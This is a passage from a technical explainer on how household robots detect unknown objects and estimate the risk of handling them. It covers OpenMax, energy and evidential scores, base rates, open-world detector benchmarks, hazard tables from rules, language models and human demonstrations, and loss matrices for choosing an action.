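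The second version had an extra "not known" output and assigned nearly all of those objects to it. But the detector kept only its 100 highest-scoring boxes per image, and patches of background scored higher on "not known" than real objects did (a median of 0.84 against 0.69), so only 0.5% of the unknown objects reached the final output. The third version kept the 100 boxes that seemed to fit an object best, regardless of class, and found 43.5% of the unknown objects. Its accuracy on known classes was within one point of the first version's. Simply adding an "other" class to an existing detector may therefore make it miss objects that it would otherwise have detected but misnamed.

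### Thresholds on confidence, energy and distance

Calculating a novelty score from what the network already produces takes less work than changing the network. The robot flags an object as unknown when the score crosses a threshold.

The simplest score is the highest softmax share. A threshold of 0.70 would also reject the ambiguous cylinder, which scored 0.50 for mug and 0.45 for can. Bendale and Boult describe such a threshold as a way to reject uncertain predictions, which is different from rejecting unknown classes. They report that only a small fraction of unknown inputs receive low confidence.

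The energy score uses the raw scores before softmax removes their overall level:

E = −log Σ exp(z(j))

Scores of 4, 2 and 1 give an energy of −4.2. Scores of −6, −8 and −9 give an energy of 5.8, although their softmax shares are the same. The higher energy suggests that the image matches none of the classes. However, a shiny metal cylinder may get a high raw score for "can" from its shape alone, and its energy will then be low even if the object is not a can.

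Distance methods use the network's internal features instead of its scores. The software can measure how far a new object's features lie from those of the nearest training examples. It can also use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the distance from a class average relative to the normal spread of that class in each direction. These methods test more directly whether the network has seen anything similar. However, poor light or steam can also increase the distance, so a large distance may mean an out-of-distribution picture of an ordinary mug.

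Engineers often set the threshold so that 95% of known test objects pass. This fixes the false alarm rate at 5%, at least in conditions like those of the test, but does not indicate how many novel objects the robot will catch.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult designed OpenMax, a replacement for softmax that has a place for the unknown class. It takes probability away from classes whose typical examples look unlike the new object. The method has five steps:

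1. The engineer runs the training images through the network and keeps those that it classifies correctly. Averaging their raw scores gives each class a typical pattern. A typical mug, for instance, might score high for "mug", moderately for "bowl" and low for "can".
2. For each class, the engineer measures how far the kept images lie from this average and fits a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest.
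3. For a new image, the software measures the distance to each class average. The fitted curve converts it into a figure F between 0 and 1, where 1 means farther out than practically any training example.
4. The software reduces the scores of the highest-ranked classes and gives what it removes to the unknown class.
5. It applies softmax to the longer list. It rejects the object if the unknown class has the largest share or if the largest share is below a threshold.

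*Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) writes the weight in the fourth step as

w(i) = 1 − ((α − rank(i)) / α) × F(d(i))

Here α is the number of top classes to adjust, rank(i) is 1 for the class with the highest score, and d(i) is the distance from the average of class i. The weight w(i) is 1 for classes outside the top α. Each score z(i) becomes w(i) × z(i), and the unknown class's score is the sum of (1 − w(i)) × z(i).

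Suppose α is 3, and the candle in a tin produces the familiar scores of 4, 2 and 1 but lies far from all three averages.

| | Mug | Plastic bottle | Aerosol can | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 4 | 2 | 1 | none |
| F | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | none |
| Weight | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | none |
| Revised score | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1 | 3 |
| Softmax share | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | none |
| OpenMax share | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.63 |

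If the object were instead close to the average mug, with an F of 0 for that class, the unknown share would be about 3%.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax with a network trained to recognise 1,000 classes of object. They used 50,000 images from those classes, 15,000 from 360 other classes and 15,000 artificial "fooling" images, which people cannot recognise but networks label with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. Half of the unknown images were artificial, and a household robot will rarely meet anything like them.

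The method has trouble detecting novel objects that closely resemble a known class. Bendale and Boult expect it to miss a new type of shark if the network was trained on other sharks, and the same reasoning applies to a candle in a tin that looks like a can. The result also changes when the same amount is added to every raw score, which doesn't affect softmax. With scores of −6, −8 and −9, multiplying by the same weights raises the scores, and the unknown share falls from 63% to under 3%. An engineer should check that the top scores are positive before using the formula.

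The share that OpenMax assigns to the unknown class is also not a measured frequency. It changes with α and with the number of distances in the Weibull fit, which Bendale and Boult chose using sample images from unknown classes. *C²T-OpenMax* (2026) builds on OpenMax to recognise Wi-Fi devices by their radio signals, and sets the rejection threshold using only known devices.

### Belief that stays uncommitted

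Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, lets a system assign belief to a set of classes without dividing it among them. These amounts, called masses, add up to one. For a blurred metallic cylinder, the system might put 0.50 on "mug", 0.05 on "can", 0.25 on "mug or can" and 0.20 on "any class".

The theory then gives a range for each class. The lower end, called belief, counts only the mass assigned to that class alone. The upper end, called plausibility, counts all the mass compatible with that class. For the can, the range is 0.05 to 0.50. A cautious robot could use the upper end in its risk calculation.

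If the list contains only mug, bottle and can, the uncommitted 0.20 still refers to one of those three, so it is not the probability that the object is unknown. To represent that possibility, the developer has to add "none of these" as a fourth candidate. Its range is then 0 to 0.20, which accurately describes a system that has no specific evidence for a novel object but cannot rule one out.

Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their masses, discarding the combinations that contradict each other and rescaling the rest. Lotfi Zadeh showed that rescaling can produce unreasonable results. Suppose a camera puts 99% on "mug" and 1% on "can", while a second sensor puts 99% on "bottle" and 1% on "can". The sources overlap only on "can", with a product of 0.0001, and rescaling raises this to 1, even though both sensors gave it only 1%. Philippe Smets's transferable belief model skips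 the rescaling and keeps the conflicting mass as a separate figure, which engineers can treat as a hint that the true class is missing from the list.

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir brought uncommitted belief to neural networks in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018). Their network outputs an amount of evidence e(k), zero or more, for each of K classes. The formulas are

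S = Σ (e(k) + 1), b(k) = e(k) / S, u = K / S

where b(k) is the belief in class k and u is the uncommitted part. Evidence of 24 for mug, 2 for bottle and 1 for can gives S = 30, beliefs of 0.80, 0.07 and 0.03, and an uncommitted 0.10. With no evidence at all, u is 1. The network needs only one pass per image, so it is much faster than an ensemble.

The main criticism is that training doesn't teach the network how much evidence it should have, because each training image comes with a correct label but no correct value for u. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) that minimising a loss of this kind does not reward a network for representing its missing knowledge faithfully. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), Shen and colleagues showed that the reported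 uncertainty remains even with unlimited data, which should eliminate uncertainty due to missing knowledge. They regard the methods as closer to energy-based novelty detection. So u can serve as another novelty score, but a value of 0.10 does not mean a 10% chance that the object is new.

### From a novelty score to a probability

To convert a score into a probability, an engineer needs to know how often the detector flags novel objects, how often it flags known ones, and how common novel objects are (the base rate). Suppose 2% of the objects a robot encounters are novel, and its detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the known ones. The expected counts among 1,000 objects are as follows.

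| | Novel | Known | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The probability that a flagged object is novel is therefore 18/67, or about 27%. For an unflagged object, it is 2/933, or about 0.2%. This detector catches nine in ten novel objects but still raises nearly three false alarms for each true one, because known objects are so much more common.

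The robot can add the 27% to its class probabilities as the probability of "unknown". In the hob example, the mug, bottle and can had probabilities of 80%, 12% and 3%. Scaling these to fill the remaining 73% gives 62%, 9% and 2%. This rescaling assumes that every known class triggers false alarms equally often. If dented aerosol cans do so four times as often as mugs, the flag is also evidence for the can, and the ratio of can to mug should rise fourfold.

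A flag also doesn't distinguish a score just over the threshold from an extreme one. With enough test objects, the engineer can divide the scores into ranges and calculate a likelihood ratio for each. If 10% of novel objects but only 0.2% of known ones fall in the top range, the ratio is 50. Multiplying the starting odds of 2 to 98 by 50 gives odds of 100 to 98, or a probability of about 51% that the object is novel. In a middle range with 20% of the novel objects and 10% of the known ones, the ratio is 2 and the probability is about 4%.

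Nobody has pictures of the unknown objects a robot will meet, so engineers have to estimate the detection rate using other objects. They commonly leave some classes out of training and test the detector on those. The result depends on which classes they leave out. A detector may flag 99% of garden tools and 40% of tin candles, so its overall rate depends on how many of each turn up.

### Why the base rate is uncertain

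The base rate belongs to the place where the robot works. A hotel kitchen with standard equipment may contain almost nothing new, while a hobby workshop may be full of objects that the developers never listed. It can also change within one home, after a birthday or a house move, and it falls when developers add classes. With the same detector, the meaning of a flag changes a great deal:

| Share of novel objects | Chance that a flagged object is novel |
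|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 10% | 67% |

If an engineer inspects 200 objects in a home and finds 4 novel ones, the estimated share of novel objects is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. The chance that a flagged object is novel could then be anywhere from 8% to 49%. The engineer must also decide whether to count objects or encounters. For example, a robot that encounters the same strange vase every morning for a month has 30 encounters with one novel object.

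A quick way to estimate the share of novel objects is to work backward from the flag rate. If 6.7% of objects in a home trigger a flag, the assumed detection and false alarm rates imply that 2% are novel. But if dim light raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 7%, a home with no novel objects will have a flag rate of 7%, and the same calculation will give an estimate of 2.4%. Until someone has checked a sample of objects by hand, it is safer to use the high end of the plausible range in the risk calculation. How much the difference matters depends on the loss assigned to the unknown class.

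### What current detectors achieve

In practice, the share of correct flags can be lower than 27%. *DualMem* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 10% of the boxes that three detectors labelled "unknown" contained an object from the classes held back for the test. For PROB, one of the three, 9% did, while 46% fell on background, 24% fell on known objects, and the rest overlapped an object too little to be clear. A detector considers many boxes per image, most of them empty, so the base rate of unknown objects is far lower per box than per object.

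These figures probably understate performance because the labels are incomplete. The test images have labels for only 80 classes, so a correct box around anything else counts as background. When Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) relabelled a similar test set of about 900 images for *Beyond Known Objects*, the number of labelled unknown objects rose from 433 to 1,853.

Xiao and colleagues also built a filter that compares each flagged region with stored examples of novel objects and of background, and discards the region if it is much more similar to the background. With a threshold meant to discard at most 10% of true unknowns, the filter removed 45% to 66% of the background alarms. It needs labelled examples of novel objects from the start, which a new robot may not have.

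Detectors also miss many unknown objects. On a standard benchmark with 20 known and 60 unknown classes, OW-DETR found 7.5% of the unknown objects in 2022 and OrthogonalDet found 24.6% in 2024. NEST found 43.5% in 2026, partly because it uses more of its 100 boxes for unknown objects. With equal numbers of these boxes, NEST still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects as each detector it was compared with.

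A second kind of benchmark measures how well a score separates right detections from wrong ones. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) found serious faults in the benchmark of this kind that most studies used. Its "unknown" images contained people and dining tables, which the detectors had learned. In one part of the benchmark, 59% of the images produced no detections, so the published scores described only the other 41% and did not penalize a detector that missed every unknown object.

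Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images and sorted the rest by similarity to the known classes. Detectors found unknown objects more easily when they resembled a known class, such as a zebra for a detector trained to recognize horses, but were also more likely to misname them. They found fewer of the very different objects, though they seldom misnamed those. The candle in a tin on a worktop resembles a known class, so a detector may misname it. A robot may need a depth sensor to find objects that look very different from the known classes.

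Zhang, Lu and Betz tried to get better results from an existing detector without retraining it. They used the negative-aware norm, which adds up the sizes of an object's internal features and divides the total by the number of features above zero. For example, the feature lists (3, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both add up to 4, but their norms are 2 and 1. A high norm suggests a familiar class in image classification, but in the detector it was high for both known and unknown objects, and sometimes for edges and small fragments.

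They therefore combined the norm with the detector's confidence and the size and position of the box. A small model, trained on about 400 images with labelled known and unknown objects, uses these inputs to give each box an object score, which estimates whether the box contains any object. The system treats a box with high confidence as a known object, and one with low confidence but a high object score as unknown. The following results compare the system with four earlier detectors on the relabelled images.

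| Detector | Unknown objects found | Unknowns given a known name | Training time (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 13.5% | 3,755 | 323 |
| CAT | 9.6% | 4,131 | 476 |
| PROB | 37.6% | 1,855 | 140 |
| HYP-OW | 37.5% | 881 | 142 |
| Negative-aware norm | 39.2% | 308 | 0.02 |

Some counts of wrong names exceed 1,853, the number of unknown objects, presumably because a detector can report one object several times. The percentages average over strict requirements for how closely a box must fit the object, so the share of objects found at least roughly would be higher.

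The new system finds only slightly more objects than the next best method, but it gives far fewer wrong names, 308 against 881. The norm contributes little, since the system still found 37.4% of the objects without it. Training times are hard to compare because the new system starts from a finished detector and learns from labelled unknown objects, which most methods of this kind don't use. The system also accepts any name the detector gives with high confidence, so a candle confidently labelled as a can will never be classed as unknown.

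### Models with an open vocabulary

Open-vocabulary models match pictures to words, so a developer can add "candle in a tin" to the list without new training. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim that nothing is unknown to such models any more by showing them a picture after removing its correct name from the list. A model with reliable confidence estimates should then have low confidence in every remaining name.

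The six image classifiers in the test accepted many wrong answers. With a threshold that kept 95% of their correct answers, only 46% to 58% of the accepted answers were correct. Those percentages depend on the test's share of unknown pictures, which was higher than a home would have. The published counts imply that the classifiers accepted about 53% to 69% of the pictures whose name was missing, a rate that doesn't depend on that share. Seven open-vocabulary detectors produced 20 to 300 wrong detections per image before any threshold, and a threshold that kept 95% of the correct detections left at least three or four wrong ones for each correct one.

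Miller and colleagues found that lengthening the list of names to cover more objects lowered accuracy, because each extra name is another chance for a mistake. They also tried adding 2,500 meaningless words, such as "braxl", so that unknown objects would match those instead of real names. For one classifier, ImageBind, this cut the wrong answers on unknown pictures from 50,000 to about 23,000, but it also reduced accuracy on known ones from 76.8% to 68.4%.

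These models are now old, but later work describes similar failures. *OOVDet* (2026) reports that its baseline detector often gave objects outside its vocabulary a name from the list, with high confidence. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to insert unusual objects into street photographs. The detectors missed some of these objects, and whether they did depended more on an object's position than on what it was.

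A robot can avoid part of the problem by locating an object before trying to name it. Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter (2026), in *Identifying the Unknown*, did this for NICOL, a humanoid robot that sits at a table. They pasted images of objects into 7,500 pictures of the empty table and trained a network to reconstruct the table without the objects. When a real object is on the table, the reconstruction differs from the camera image, and the software draws a box around the difference. A second network then names the contents of the box, choosing from about 43,000 nouns.

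On 38 images with 48 different unusual objects, the system found and correctly named up to 82.6% of the objects. YOLOE, the only other detector the researchers found that works without a list of candidates, reached 14.2% and produced many confident false detections. In a larger test with more ordinary objects, the first stage alone scored 88% on a standard measure of whether the boxes were in the right place. Processing took about half a second per image, which is too slow for a control loop but fast enough for deciding where to put something down.

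The comparison favours the new system because it had learned this particular table and YOLOE had not. The new system works only where the developers can photograph the empty surroundings. It treats anything left on the table during that session as background, so it wouldn't later flag an aerosol can that had been there. It can also misname an object, so the name needs its own calibrated probability. But the first stage flags both a candle and a mug as things that don't belong to the table, so the robot can keep clear of either before identifying it.

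Instead of giving an unknown object a wrong name or no name, a system can give it a vaguer one. Besides its detector, NEST has a component that assigns each unknown object to a broader group, such as "animal", "vehicle" or "furniture". It represents each group by the features of its known members and leaves room around them for new ones. In a test with 60 known and 20 unknown classes, it chose the right group for 49.5% of the unknown objects that the detector found. This was 27% of all the unknown objects, including those the detector missed.

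## Linking object classes to hazards

The robot at the hob now has a probability for each class, including the unknown class. To judge the danger, it also needs a table of each class's hazard attributes. Developers can write the table by hand, get it from a language model, or derive it from how people handle objects.

### Building the table

*HomeSafeBench* (2025), a test of home safety inspection in simulated rooms, includes a handmade table of the hazardous attributes of 367 objects. Two people independently decided which objects were flammable, electrical, likely to fall or trip someone, or unsafe for children, and a third settled their disagreements. An object could have several of these attributes. The annotators also marked 136 places, such as the top of a refrigerator or the area near a stove, and gave each one a single type of hazard. An object creates a hazard only in a place that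 matches one of its attributes, so a tea towel is a fire hazard near the stove but not in the sink.

A yes or no is often too crude for a whole class of objects. For example, some plastic bottles hold fizzy drinks under pressure but most don't, so the entry for "pressurised" should be a probability. The figures below are illustrative.

| Class | Class probability | Chance of being pressurised | Chance of being flammable |
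|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Plastic bottle | 0.12 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Aerosol can | 0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| Unknown | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The probability that the object has an attribute a is then

P(a) = Σ p(k) × P(a | k)

Here p(k) is the probability of class k, P(a | k) is the chance that an object of that class has the attribute, and the sum includes the unknown class. For "pressurised", this gives 0.80 × 0 + 0.12 × 0.1 + 0.03 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.047, or 4.7%.

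The entry for the unknown class is the hardest to fill in. An engineer could list household products outside the known classes and count how many are pressurised, but the result depends on which products are listed. The total probability that the object is pressurised would be 4.2% if no unknown objects were pressurised and 9.2% if all were. This entry matters more once a novelty detector has flagged the object. With the unknown probability at 27%, as in the earlier example, the total is about 6% if one unknown object in ten is pressurised and about 30% if all are.

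Attributes also tend to occur together, so the robot should calculate the probability of a combination for each class and then add the results. The table gives a 17.5% chance that the object is flammable. Multiplying that by the 4.7% chance that it is pressurised gives a 0.8% chance that it is both, but the aerosol can, which is both, has a probability of 3% by itself.

### Class, action and surroundings

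A cup of water is harmless on a bare table but dangerous when a robot tilts it over a laptop. *HazardArena* (2026), a set of simulated household tests, therefore doesn't label any object as safe or unsafe in itself. It uses pairs of scenes in which the robot makes much the same movement, such as inserting something into an electrical outlet, and only the objects' roles determine whether the result is hazardous.

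*Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots* (Ertle, 2013) separates three roles in an accident: the source of the harmful energy, whatever releases it, and the target. When a robot puts a plastic salad bowl on a hot stove, the bowl contains no dangerous energy; the stove is the source, the robot's action causes the release, and the people in the home are among the targets. Ertle argued that robot safety research had concentrated on collisions, where the robot itself is the source, and had neglected accidents in which a robot brings two objects together.

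A table of hazards between objects can become very large. A list of 338 kinds of object, the size of one described below, has about 57,000 pairs. A person who spent one minute on each would need more than 950 hours, before considering whether one object is above, beside or inside the other. Ten attributes have only 55 pairs, and a rule about attributes, such as "keep flammable things away from heat sources", covers thousands of pairs of objects, including ones nobody thought to list.

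### Rules written by engineers

In *Online Risk Assessment for Safe Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Voos and Ertle wrote risk rules in fuzzy logic, which lets a statement such as "the distance is small" be partly true. The rules grade the risk of a situation as zero, small, medium, large or very large, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also use the confidence of the robot's object recognition. For example, delivering medicine has a large risk by default, but a small one if the robot is highly confident that it is holding the right yellow box.

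The test used a wheeled robot with a light arm. Seven seconds in, the robot received the order to deliver the medicine. Its confidence that the box was yellow started low and rose as the lighting improved, which lowered the calculated risk. This single demonstration shows that the calculation runs on a robot, but not how often the rules give the right answer.

Ertle later developed a procedure for writing such rules, which he called Safety Principles. Engineers start with a matrix for identifying hazards, describe each hazard, make a first estimate of its risk and then write a general rule. He preferred simple rules to accurate ones. An accurate rule for the salad bowl would use the melting point of polypropylene (130 °C), its ignition temperature (350 °C) and the heat radiating from the hob plate. But each extra measurement can fail, so Ertle proposed always treating the plate as hot and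 never putting anything burnable near it. The robot will sometimes avoid a cold hob unnecessarily, but it doesn't depend on a temperature reading.

Engineers can read, check and correct such rules, and manufacturers need that kind of documentation to show that a robot meets safety standards. Ertle also pointed out that a robot learning about danger from its own mistakes has to make them first. The main weakness of hand-written rules is that they are incomplete. Both works acknowledge this and propose that the robot learn more rules later, for instance from a human supervisor.

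### Rules from a language model

The safety filter of Brunke and colleagues gets its rules from GPT-4o, a language model. The software prompts the model to determine which of 12 spatial relations, such as "above" and "under", are unsafe, whether the arm should approach each nearby object more cautiously, and whether it may rotate what it holds. Near a laptop, the arm must therefore also move a cup of water slowly and keep it upright, but it can carry a dry sponge without these restrictions.

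The researchers checked the model's answers against more than 50 rules they had written themselves. When they asked for all the rules at once, the model found 78% of the correct ones, and 29% of the rules it gave were correct. When they asked about one pair of objects and one relation at a time, it found 99%, and 60% of the rules it gave were correct. They had adjusted the wording of the questions until the results on this set were good enough, so the figures may be lower for new objects.

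The remaining errors are mostly unnecessary rules, which are less serious than missing ones. In a small user study, people steering the arm moved 132 bottles an hour with the filter and 120 without it, so the restrictions didn't slow them down in that task. Without the filter, they broke a rule 5% of the time.

The trials also show how much the rules depend on what the robot holds. At a table with a laptop and books, an arm that avoided only collisions broke no semantic rules when its gripper was empty. It broke them in 42% of time steps when holding a cup of water and in 51% when holding a lit candle.

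The software runs the query for each position several times and uses the majority answer, so a six-to-four vote becomes a definite rule. Developers could instead store the 60% in the hazard table, but they would first have to check its calibration, as with any other confidence score.

### Rules from the camera image

A list of object names leaves out how the objects are arranged, so traffic cones stacked in a corner would be listed the same way as a line of cones closing off a corridor. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called CORE that gives the camera image itself to a vision-language model. The model's instructions describe general categories, such as signs of danger and surfaces meant for travel, rather than specific objects. The model outputs rules that combine an object with one of four relations: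 on, near, around or between. For example, "around wet floor sign" marks the floor near the sign as unsafe. Other software finds the objects in the image and transfers the rules to a map of the floor, and a safety filter keeps the robot out of the unsafe areas.

The researchers tested CORE on twelve simulated driving tasks. In half of them, the robot's ordinary controller tried to do something unsafe.

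| Setting | Unsafe tasks | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | Cross a line of cones; pass within 1 metre of a working forklift | Cross an open space; drive down a narrow aisle |
| Hospital | Enter the area around a wet floor sign; drive close to a person | Use a hallway; cross a waiting area |
| Outdoors | Go over a kerb instead of using the ramp; cut across grass | Cross a car park; follow a pavement |

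Each task ran five times. CORE prevented the violation in 28 of the 30 unsafe runs and completed 29 of the 30 safe ones. A version with rules a language model generated before the robot saw the place prevented only 5 of the 30 violations, and a filter that only avoided obstacles prevented none. On a real four-legged robot in a laboratory, CORE succeeded in 13 of 15 unsafe runs and 13 of 15 safe ones. Most of those failures came from errors in detecting or locating objects, which better rules would not have prevented.

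In one failed simulation, the model listed a bin and a table as obstacles but left out the wet floor sign, although it was visible in the image. Each reply takes about 4 seconds, in which the robot can travel about 1.4 metres at its top speed, so it gets only about three looks at a hazard that starts 4 metres away. Ravichandran and colleagues calculated that at least 90% of journeys should be safe if each look has about a 75% chance of detecting a hazard, whatever the surroundings. They acknowledge that this assumption is optimistic. If the model instead failed every time in a quarter of situations, the guarantee would fall to 75%. The calculation uses an average error rate because the system does not measure how uncertain the model is about a particular image.

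CORE guides a moving robot and has no rules for what an arm should do with an object. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model for that purpose. The system first checks whether to refuse the task because it could cause irreversible harm. If it accepts the task, the model identifies pairs of objects that could be dangerous together and the positions to avoid. Checking for refusal first matters when the task is to leave an aerosol can on a hot hob, because no path makes that safe.

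### Risk learned from people

People show what they consider risky by how far they keep things apart. In *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025) used this to build a system that learns risk from seven videos, each 30 seconds to 2 minutes long, of a person safely moving one object around another. The system needs no recordings of accidents, which avoids the problem Ertle raised about learning from mistakes.

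Seven videos cover few objects, so the researchers combined them with ratings from ChatGPT. The model listed 338 kinds of object found in kitchens, bedrooms, offices and garages, and rated about 60,000 pairs from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe). The safety score of a pair at distance d is

v(d) = L(d) × P

L(d) is the share of distances in the safe demonstrations that were below d, and P is the rating converted to a number between 0 and 1. If people never brought a cup within 20 centimetres of a laptop, L and the score are both zero at 10 centimetres.

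This product would give the worst-rated pairs, those with a P of zero, a score of zero even across a large room. The researchers therefore replace P with 1 − exp(−0.5d) × (1 − P), where d is the distance in metres. For these pairs, the replacement value is 0.05 at 10 centimetres and 0.39 at 1 metre.

In 16 tasks with a robot arm, 14 people rated how risky the movements looked. The system's movements got the best rating 134 times out of 224, compared with 62 for a person steering the arm and 13 and 14 for two learned controllers. The system got one of the best two ratings 196 times, nearly the same as the human operator's 191. The study didn't count spills or injuries, so these results only show how careful the movements looked to the raters.

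In a second test, the system had to identify the most and least risky of five movements with a cup in each of two scenes. It agreed with 17 human raters on all four answers. ChatGPT and Gemini, in their slower reasoning modes, agreed with the raters on every answer for the kitchen scene but identified the riskiest movement in the shelf scene in only one of six attempts. However, they saw only the first and last image of each movement, while the system used 20 images.

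Chen and colleagues say that only the order of the scores has physical meaning. A robot can use the scores to choose the safer of two paths, but it can't treat a score of 0.4 as a 40% chance of harm. It therefore can't use them directly in a calculation that weighs a melted bottle against a burst can.

### Objects missing from the table

The four approaches treat an unlisted object differently.

| Approach | What happens to an object without an entry |
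|---|---|
| Hand-written rules (Voos and Ertle) | Only the default rules apply |
| Language model (Brunke and colleagues) | The object gets the closest name on a fixed list, and the rules for that name |
| Camera image (Ravichandran and colleagues) | There is no fixed list, but an object that the model doesn't mention gets no safety margin |
| Human videos and ratings (Chen and colleagues) | The object gets the ratings of the closest of 338 categories; L(d) depends on its appearance |

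With hand-written rules, the risk assigned to an unrecognised object depends on each rule's default. The medicine rule starts with a large risk, which evidence can lower, so an unrecognised box remains risky. Another rule makes the risk of a collision large if the robot is close to an object and highly confident that the object is a person. Under that rule alone, a person whom the robot fails to recognise adds little risk. Rules that start with a large risk are therefore safer for unknown objects.

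Taking the closest match is least reliable when two objects look alike but have different hazards. The 338 categories include soda cans, paint cans and spray bottles, but no aerosol cans. An aerosol can would therefore get the ratings of another object, perhaps a soda can, which would be a poor guide to the danger of an aerosol can on a hob. Close matches work in many cases. Chen and colleagues report good results with a drone, which was in neither the videos nor the list, but its hazards are probably similar to those of other fragile electronics.

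CORE counts an area as safe only if the model has named it as a surface for travel. This is a useful safeguard because the robot still avoids an object on the floor that the model didn't name. However, the floor next to the object still counts as safe, so the safeguard is enough for a box but not for a wet floor sign, which marks a hazard in the floor around it.

A robot that keeps its class probabilities can estimate risk better than one that relies on the single closest match. It can apply the formula for P(a) to all the plausible names and add the entry for the unknown class. The estimate then includes the risk that the object is an aerosol can, even when "soda can" is the closest match, provided that someone has put aerosol cans on the list.

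### Recognising a hazard without a name

A robot may detect signs of a hazard, such as a thin metal edge or rising steam, without identifying the object. Developers can train a network to recognise attributes such as "sharp" and "hot" directly, with a separate yes-or-no output for each because one object can be both. A network that has learned "sharp" from knives, scissors and saws may also recognise that the blade of an unfamiliar tool is sharp.

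The network's estimate for a particular object can replace the general entry for the unknown class. Suppose an object has a 27% probability of belonging to the unknown class, and one in ten unknown objects is sharp. The unknown class then adds 2.7 percentage points to the probability that the object is sharp. If the network detects an edge and gives this object an 80% chance of being sharp, the contribution rises to about 22 points. A visible blade should also lower the probability of "mug", so the robot shouldn't treat the two networks' outputs from the same image as independent evidence.

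In the system by Chen and colleagues, the component trained on videos already works without object names. It maps the appearance of two objects directly to the distances that people kept between them. In their examples, the combined system identified a box cutter and a keyboard as risky, although neither appeared in the videos. But the ratings list includes both, so this doesn't show that appearance alone would have been enough.

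Developers also have to distinguish an object's attributes from its current state. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a beaker, which is breakable even when it isn't broken. In the paper's experiments, a list of such attributes helped the weakest model, LLaVA, which had failed to identify any hazards correctly from images alone. Stronger models sometimes did worse with the list because they reported hazards that weren't visible in the scene. A robot should therefore use "breakable" to decide how to move, and look for separate evidence before reporting an accident.

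Many serious hazards can't be seen. A ceramic hob plate can look the same hot or cold, and a closed bottle may contain water or bleach. A thermal camera can measure the plate's temperature, and force sensors in the arm can detect a heavy load. Pressure is harder to detect, because a rigid can looks and feels much the same whether or not it is pressurized. The robot has to infer it from a nozzle, a printed warning or the name of the object.

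Class names therefore matter most for the least visible hazards. A network trained to recognise "pressurised" from pictures of aerosol cans has learned what aerosol cans look like, and it may give a low score to a small gas cartridge of another shape. Engineers can test for this by leaving whole classes out of training, as they do for novelty detectors. If the network fails the test, a low score should not reduce the general hazard entry for the unknown class.

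### How severe each hazard is

A robot can compare actions only after an object's attributes have been linked to possible losses. Long, Long and colleagues (2018) oppose leaving this step to the robot. They studied robots for dismantling nuclear facilities, where a typical job is to carry radioactive debris out of a sealed glovebox. They argue that it is unreasonable and perhaps unethical to expect a robot to calculate the severity of everything that can go wrong in such a changing and unfamiliar environment. They want the robot to report how likely a failure is and a human operator to judge how much it matters.

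Long and colleagues' own system shows how hard it is to leave severity out. In a simulation, a humanoid robot moved a book past a stack of other books with its left hand, its right hand, or both. The software scored the risk of collision and the risk of falling over separately. The two-handed method had the lowest scores and no failures in ten trials, while the one-handed methods failed about half the time. To combine the two scores, however, the researchers gave falling more weight than colliding, which they describe as a simplified form of severity. A household robot also has no trained operator to judge each case.

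A robot may need only rough categories of severity. Voos and Ertle argue that people act sensibly on such categories. For example, someone about to touch a stove that may be hot treats it as a moderate risk without calculating anything. Voos and Ertle use five grades for the risk of a whole situation, but an engineer could use the same labels for the severity of an outcome, such as "small" for a melted bottle and "very large" for a burst can.

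Whether this works depends on the numbers assigned to the five grades. If they are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, "small" is 0.25 and "very large" is 1. The bottle, with a probability of 12%, and the can, with a probability of 3%, then each contribute 0.03 to the risk of using the hob. The robot would give a possible explosion the same weight as some melted plastic. If each grade is instead ten times as bad as the one below, "small" is 1 and "very large" is 1,000. The bottle then contributes 0.12 and the can 30. Even if the engineer has overestimated the severity of a burst can tenfold, the can still contributes 25 times as much as the bottle.

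Rough grades are therefore good enough when outcomes differ greatly and the scale reflects that. They are less useful when two actions have similar risks, because a change of one grade can reverse the choice. Using rough grades also leaves open which grade to give the unknown class, because it has no typical outcome to judge.

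## Computing risk and choosing an action

An engineer can turn severity grades into a decision using a loss matrix, which has a row for each action the robot could take and a column for each class the object could belong to. Each cell holds the loss from taking that action if the object belongs to that class. The hob example needs only two actions. The numbers are illustrative, and u is the loss if the object belongs to no known class.

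| Action | Mug | Plastic bottle | Aerosol can | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place on the hob | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | u |
| Ask the user | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

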